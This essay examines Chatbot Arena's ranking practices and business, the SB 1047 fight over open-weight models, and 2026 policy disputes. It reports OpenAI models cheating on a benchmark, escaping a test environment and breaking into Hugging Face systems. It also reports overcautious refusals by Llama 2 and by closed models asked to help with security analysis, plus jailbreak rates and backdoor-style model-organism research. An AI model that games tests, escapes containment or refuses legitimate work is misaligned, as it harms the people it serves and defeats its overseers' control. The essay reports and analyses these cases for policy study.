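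The unequal treatment of individual models is harder to justify. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in as many as 34 per cent of battles, while the highest figure for Reka, a small start-up, was 3.3 per cent. Arena said it shows the best models more often because visitors prefer that, which is a reasonable policy for a website. But it is a worse experimental design than the one Chiang, Gonzalez and their co-authors proposed in their 2024 paper, which was to choose the pairs where another vote would most reduce uncertainty.

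A company whose models appear in more Arena battles collects more of the questions that voters ask, and can train on them. The researchers fine-tuned three copies of a small model on data that was 0, 30 and 70 per cent from the Arena. Against one of Meta's small models, the copies won 23.5, 42.7 and 49.9 per cent of the time on Arena-Hard, a test made from Arena questions. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly, so the models had improved at the Arena's kind of question but not in general. Arena replied that Arena-Hard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge instead of human votes. The objection is fair, although the group behind the Arena had argued in 2023 that such judges match human preferences well.

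Arena listed 47 models as retired, but the researchers found 205 that it had almost stopped showing without announcing it. These included about 88 per cent of open-weight models and 80 per cent of closed ones. Removing models can distort a Bradley–Terry ranking when the mix of prompts changes over time. English fell from over 80 per cent of prompts to nearly half in under two years, so a model removed early was not tested on the Russian prompts that came later. The researchers showed in a simulation that this can reorder a ranking, but they did not show how much it had changed the real leaderboard. Arena didn't dispute the count and promised to mark retired models clearly.

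Arena also agreed that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to limit developers to about three versions and permanently publish every score. Arena's plans included neither, and it said it had always published results only for models the public could use. Outsiders still can't see how many versions a closed lab tested to get its score, which is a serious gap in a public check.

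### The company

Even as a student project, the Arena took money from companies with an interest in its results. The 2024 paper acknowledges support from Google, Microsoft and Andreessen Horowitz. The project has since become a company called Arena. It raised $150 million in January 2026 and another $200 million in October, when investors valued it at $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Both of Inferact's lead investors took part in the October round, and one of them, Lightspeed, co-led it.

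Arena's income threatens its independence more than its investors do. Voting is free, but since September 2025 the company has sold AI developers and other businesses detailed analyses of how models perform, based on the public's feedback. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported that this service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June, up from $30 million for the company in January. 杨 (2026), in *AI评测平台Arena完成2亿美元B轮融资*, reported for the Chinese news site DoNews that Arena argues the industry needs a neutral third party. Arena may well be neutral, but some of its customers are the companies it ranks, much as bond issuers pay the agencies that rate their bonds. Arena also depends on the companies it ranks for early access to new models.

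Gonzalez doesn't appear to have a role in the company. Reports of the October round don't mention him, and his known business posts are at RunLLM and Inferact. He may own shares, but nothing public shows that he does. He helped design the method and defended it in two papers, but the testing rules and the reply to Singh and colleagues came from Arena.

With the October funding, Arena launched an Alignment Index, which ranks models on whether they do things nobody asked for, credit statements to the wrong source, or claim to have finished work they haven't done. Voters who pick the nicer answer could easily miss these faults. But the index doesn't measure whether a model refuses requests it should refuse, the problem Gonzalez raised in 2023.

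## SB 1047 and the safety case for restricting open weights

In September 2024, SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, had passed both houses of the state legislature and needed only Governor Gavin Newsom's signature. Ion Stoica and Gonzalez head the list of 228 people who signed an *Open Letter* asking him to veto it. The signatories wrote that the bill would "stifle open-source AI development" and discourage investment. In a personal message added to the letter, Gonzalez wrote that the bill "will kill open-source development of models", which "is essential for AI research ...".

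Gonzalez's claim about what research needs could be right even if his claim about what SB 1047 would have done is wrong, so the two are best tested separately.

### What the bill required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models", which took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. Before training one, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, publish a safety protocol, and be able to shut the model down. Before releasing it, the developer had to test whether it could cause or "materially enable" a critical harm. A critical harm was mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did $500 million of damage, or something equally grave. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable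 risk of such harm.

The bill held developers to "reasonable care" throughout, the usual standard in negligence cases. A court would have looked at how good the developer's protocol was, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of rivals with similar models. The state could have sought damages and a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the training computation for a first violation and up to 30 per cent for later ones.

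Two provisions mattered most for open models. The shutdown requirement covered only models and copies that the developer controlled, so developers did not have to be able to shut down copies that other people had downloaded. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model took on a developer's duties only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Fine-tuning Vicuna had cost $300, far below the $10 million threshold.

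The original developer still had to take reasonable care that modified copies did not pose an unreasonable risk. Read literally, the definition of a "derivative" includes a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which would leave out the cheap copies that people were arguing about. But the developer also had to test for the risks of later modifications, including the removal of safeguards, and both sides argued as if the bill covered cheap copies.

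### Would the bill have killed open models?

The bill would not have regulated Vicuna or similar models, but it threatened the models that such projects start from. Without LLaMA, the Berkeley students would have had nothing to fine-tune. Siddhartha Jain, a researcher at Nvidia, explained this more clearly than Gonzalez did in his own message to Newsom. Jain wrote that open-source developers rely on models from big organisations, and that the bill would make it "far too risky" for those organisations to release the weights. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, opponents most feared that companies like Meta would close their models to reduce their liability.

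In *SB 1047, AI regulation, and unlikely allies for open models*, published that July, Lambert had likewise argued that a company would be even warier of publishing a model if it might be held responsible for whatever others did to the model. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, which was about an earlier draft, granted that the bill banned no existing open model but called it "a gradual legislated phasing out of open-source AI near today's frontier", a more careful version of Gonzalez's claim.

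Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, answered some of this on 11 August 2024 in a letter to Congresswoman Zoe Lofgren, *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). He pointed out that the $100 million threshold excluded almost all developers, and that the shutdown duty ended once a model left its developer's control. Days later he amended the bill again. Calvin summarised the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which backed the bill. Wiener had made the $10 million floor for fine-tuning permanent and replaced "reasonable assurance" with the less strict "reasonable care". He had also clarified that a developer would be liable only if its model had materially helped the attacker, and not if the attacker could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch.

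Gonzalez signed the veto letter after all these changes, so his prediction has to be judged against the amended bill. The best argument for it comes from Dean Ball, a policy writer who had opposed the bill from the start. In *SB 1047 is Amended*, he argued that the bill still required developers to take care over other people's fine-tuned versions of their models, without knowing what a court would later consider reasonable. Providing "precise instructions" for a cyberattack on infrastructure could count towards a critical harm, and users could trick nearly any model of the time into giving some. Developers would also have to tell the Attorney General each year how their safeguards might fall short. Ball thought this would force open developers to admit that open models were less secure.

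"Kill" is too strong a word for what the bill would have done to open models. Even Ball claimed only that it made them "challenging, if not impossible" at future frontiers, and most of the open models that academics use would have carried no new duties. At the frontier, though, the bill would have weighed more heavily on open developers, because a closed developer can point to its monitoring and its power to cut users off, while an open developer has to make its whole case before release. Supporters could reply that if releasing weights is riskier, it should take more to show reasonable care. Nobody can now know whether Meta would have accepted that burden or stopped publishing its largest models.

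Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, but not for Gonzalez's reasons. *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) never mentions open source. Newsom objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. Acting on his objection could lead to rules for smaller models, which would be worse for university groups than SB 1047, because the bill's high threshold protected them.

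The state then passed a milder law, SB 53, which a California State Assembly analysis called "much narrower than its predecessor". It requires developers of the largest models, if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million, to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a transparency report for each model they release. An Assembly analysis of an earlier draft noted that the bill set no particular standards for these plans and only required developers to explain them. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the law has been in force since January 2026 and gives companies 15 days to report a safety incident. SB 1047 would have given them 72 hours. The bigger difference is that SB 53 relies on publicity, while SB 1047 would have forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

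Lambert warned in 2024 that anything slowing American open models would favour China. Chinese companies later took the lead in open weights even though SB 1047 never took effect. The bill would have applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it trained its models, but a Californian court would probably have had little power over a Beijing laboratory that had already put its weights online.

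### Does safety research need open models?

Gonzalez had good evidence for this claim in his own work. In September 2023 Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) released *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, a dataset of a million conversations between people and 25 chatbots on the Vicuna and Chatbot Arena websites. Gonzalez was one of the paper's senior authors. As with the smaller Arena release that July, the group left the offensive conversations in. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged about 5 per cent of the conversations, and the group found that it had missed many more offensive ones.

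The team used the data to build a moderation tool. They fine-tuned the smaller, 7-billion-parameter Vicuna on about a thousand flagged messages in each of five categories, such as harassment and self-harm, along with ordinary messages and a written explanation of each verdict. Then they tested it on 110 messages chosen because an earlier version of OpenAI's tool had missed them. On a scale from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed messages and false alarms, fine-tuning raised Vicuna's score from 0.35 to 0.65. GPT-4 scored 0.71 and OpenAI's updated tool scored 0.36, though the choice of messages put OpenAI's tool at a disadvantage. Llama 2 scored zero because it refused nearly every request to classify a message, an example of the overcaution that Arena's voters disliked.

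This work needed open weights, which let the team retrain Vicuna as they liked and let an organisation run its own moderation model without sending private messages to an outside company. But the work also needed a closed model, GPT-4, to write the explanations that Vicuna learned from.

Their safety test is weaker evidence for Gonzalez's claim. The team collected 50 conversations in which users had tried to "jailbreak" a chatbot, meaning to talk it out of its safeguards, and put the same prompts to six models. The figures are the share of attempts that produced an answer OpenAI's tool flagged:

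| Model | Weights | Successful jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 chat (13B) | open | 16% |
| Claude 2 | closed | 18% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | closed | 34% |
| GPT-4 | closed | 34% |
| Vicuna (13B) | open | 66% |
| Alpaca (13B) | open | 74% |

Llama 2 led Claude 2 by a single conversation. Safety training seems to explain the results better than openness does, since Meta had given Llama 2 a lot of it and the students had given Vicuna none. The team could also test the closed models without their weights. Open models mattered more for collecting the data. Commercial developers mostly keep their users' conversations private, and nearly half of the million conversations were with the larger Vicuna, which the students ran on their own chips.

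Researchers still use the dataset. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) draws on 777,453 of its English conversations but cautions that many users were testing the chatbots and so asked more provocative questions than usual.

The need for weights is clearest in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. A closed model's users see only its text and sometimes a few probabilities. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) concludes that open weights are enough for many interpretability questions, but that studying how training shaped a model often also requires the training data or saved intermediate versions. Gonzalez's phrase was "open-source development", and research on training often needs "open source" in the stricter sense, which covers more than the weights.

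*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) is a good example of research that can't be done through a chat window. A "model organism" is a language model that researchers have deliberately given a known quirk, to see whether their tools can find it. The team recorded differences in internal activity on 10,000 prompts and answers from an openly licensed training set for the fully open OLMo 2. They translated the differences into words and had another AI model judge whether the words revealed the quirk. How easy the quirk was to find depended strongly on how they had trained it in, so testing such tools on one kind of model is not enough reason to trust them.

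However, the model in that experiment was small, with only sixteen layers, and SB 1047 would never have covered it. Gonzalez was right that outside safety researchers need open models, but it is less clear that they need the weights of every $100 million model to be public. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only in the strongest models, but a developer could give access to those models to selected researchers only. Lambert favoured something like this in 2024, provided the AI companies did not choose the researchers.

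### Weights that cannot be recalled

If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can quickly fix it, ban the people misusing it, or withdraw it. A developer loses these options after publishing the weights, because anyone can keep a copy, retrain it to remove its safeguards, and share the altered version without the developer being able to see it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) describe this as "no undo button" in *Beyond the Binary*, a report from a Brussels think tank. They add that well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it for something harmless, and that standard tests often don't detect this.

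This is a strong case for caution because the two possible mistakes are so unequal. A company that wrongly keeps a model closed can publish it six months later, losing six months of research and business, but a company that wrongly publishes a model cannot take it back. The company also has to decide on release day, before anyone knows what people will learn to do with the model. Özcan and her colleagues accept that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, but they think waiting for it would be a poor way to find the limit of what is safe to publish.

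Open-weight developers concede much of this. Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, helped write *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). The framework acknowledges that release is irreversible and that modified copies can spread beyond anyone's control. It recommends that developers of open models react to warning signs in tests sooner than developers of closed models need to. Z.AI's admission is more credible because these risks make its models harder to sell.

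The usual reply is that what matters is marginal risk, the risk that releasing the weights adds to what closed models and existing tools already allow. If a criminal can get the same help from a search engine or by jailbreaking GPT-4, which worked in a third of the attempts in the LMSYS test, then keeping another model closed achieves little. Tse and colleagues also point out that the largest models need so much computing power that mainly well-funded groups could misuse them. They left loss of control over AI out of their list of added risks because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse.

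Marginal risk is the right thing to measure, but the baseline changes as each open model becomes one of the "existing tools" against which people judge the next. A long series of releases could therefore add a great deal of risk even if each one added little. SB 1047 partly addressed this problem. It excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, but it did not count other covered models as sources. A developer could argue that the information was in a library, but apparently not that a rival's equally large model would have supplied it.

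### The dispute in 2026

The argument returned in July 2026, when Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the price. The Trump administration considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The industry responded on 24 July with *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the letter that also defended distillation. Arena signed the first version, which NVIDIA posted. Willison counted 235 signatories by 2 August in *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Microsoft's fuller list also includes Inferact and LMSYS, but not RunLLM. All the signatories are organisations, so the letter is not evidence of Gonzalez's own views, despite his ties to Inferact and LMSYS.

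NVIDIA and the other signatories admitted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that nobody can take them back. Their main argument was that attackers will use advanced AI whatever the law says, so defenders need models they can inspect, adapt and run themselves. They also argued that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

An incident that same month supported them. While trying to cheat on a benchmark, closed OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, closed models refused to help on security grounds, so it used open models on its own machines. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* reported both the attack and the response. But OpenAI could still switch its models off. If it had published the weights,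 someone else could have kept running them.

Anthropic, which had not signed the letter, published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 27 July. He denied ever asking for a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, since law-abiding businesses are not the ones to worry about. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also disputed the letter's assumption that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that in biology it would help attackers more, because a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while defending against one takes years.

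Anthropic sells closed models, so it has as much of a commercial interest here as Nvidia does. Still, the two sides are closer than they were over SB 1047. Hardly anyone in the dispute openly wants a ban, and the signatories asked for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", which tests could help to identify. It is harder to decide what should happen when an open model fails those tests. SB 1047 would have barred its developer from releasing it. Ball objected to the bill, but he had granted in 2024 that if models became dangerous enough, a law like it would be among the mildest ways to respond. He didn't believe that they had become that dangerous. Gonzalez's message dates from the same period, so it would be unfair to treat it as a judgment on the stronger models of two years later.

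How much danger open weights add now depends partly on how far they trail closed models. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published in October 2026, Epoch AI estimated their lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months, longer than their general lag of three or four months. An attacker using an open model therefore has the abilities that closed models had in spring 2026, so the added risk is smaller than general rankings suggest. But if the lag holds, anyone will be able to download a model with October's best hacking skills by about May 2027. Half a year is long enough to repair a lot of software, provided that closed models don't refuse to help the people repairing it, but a similar lag in biology would be far too short to prepare for a new virus.
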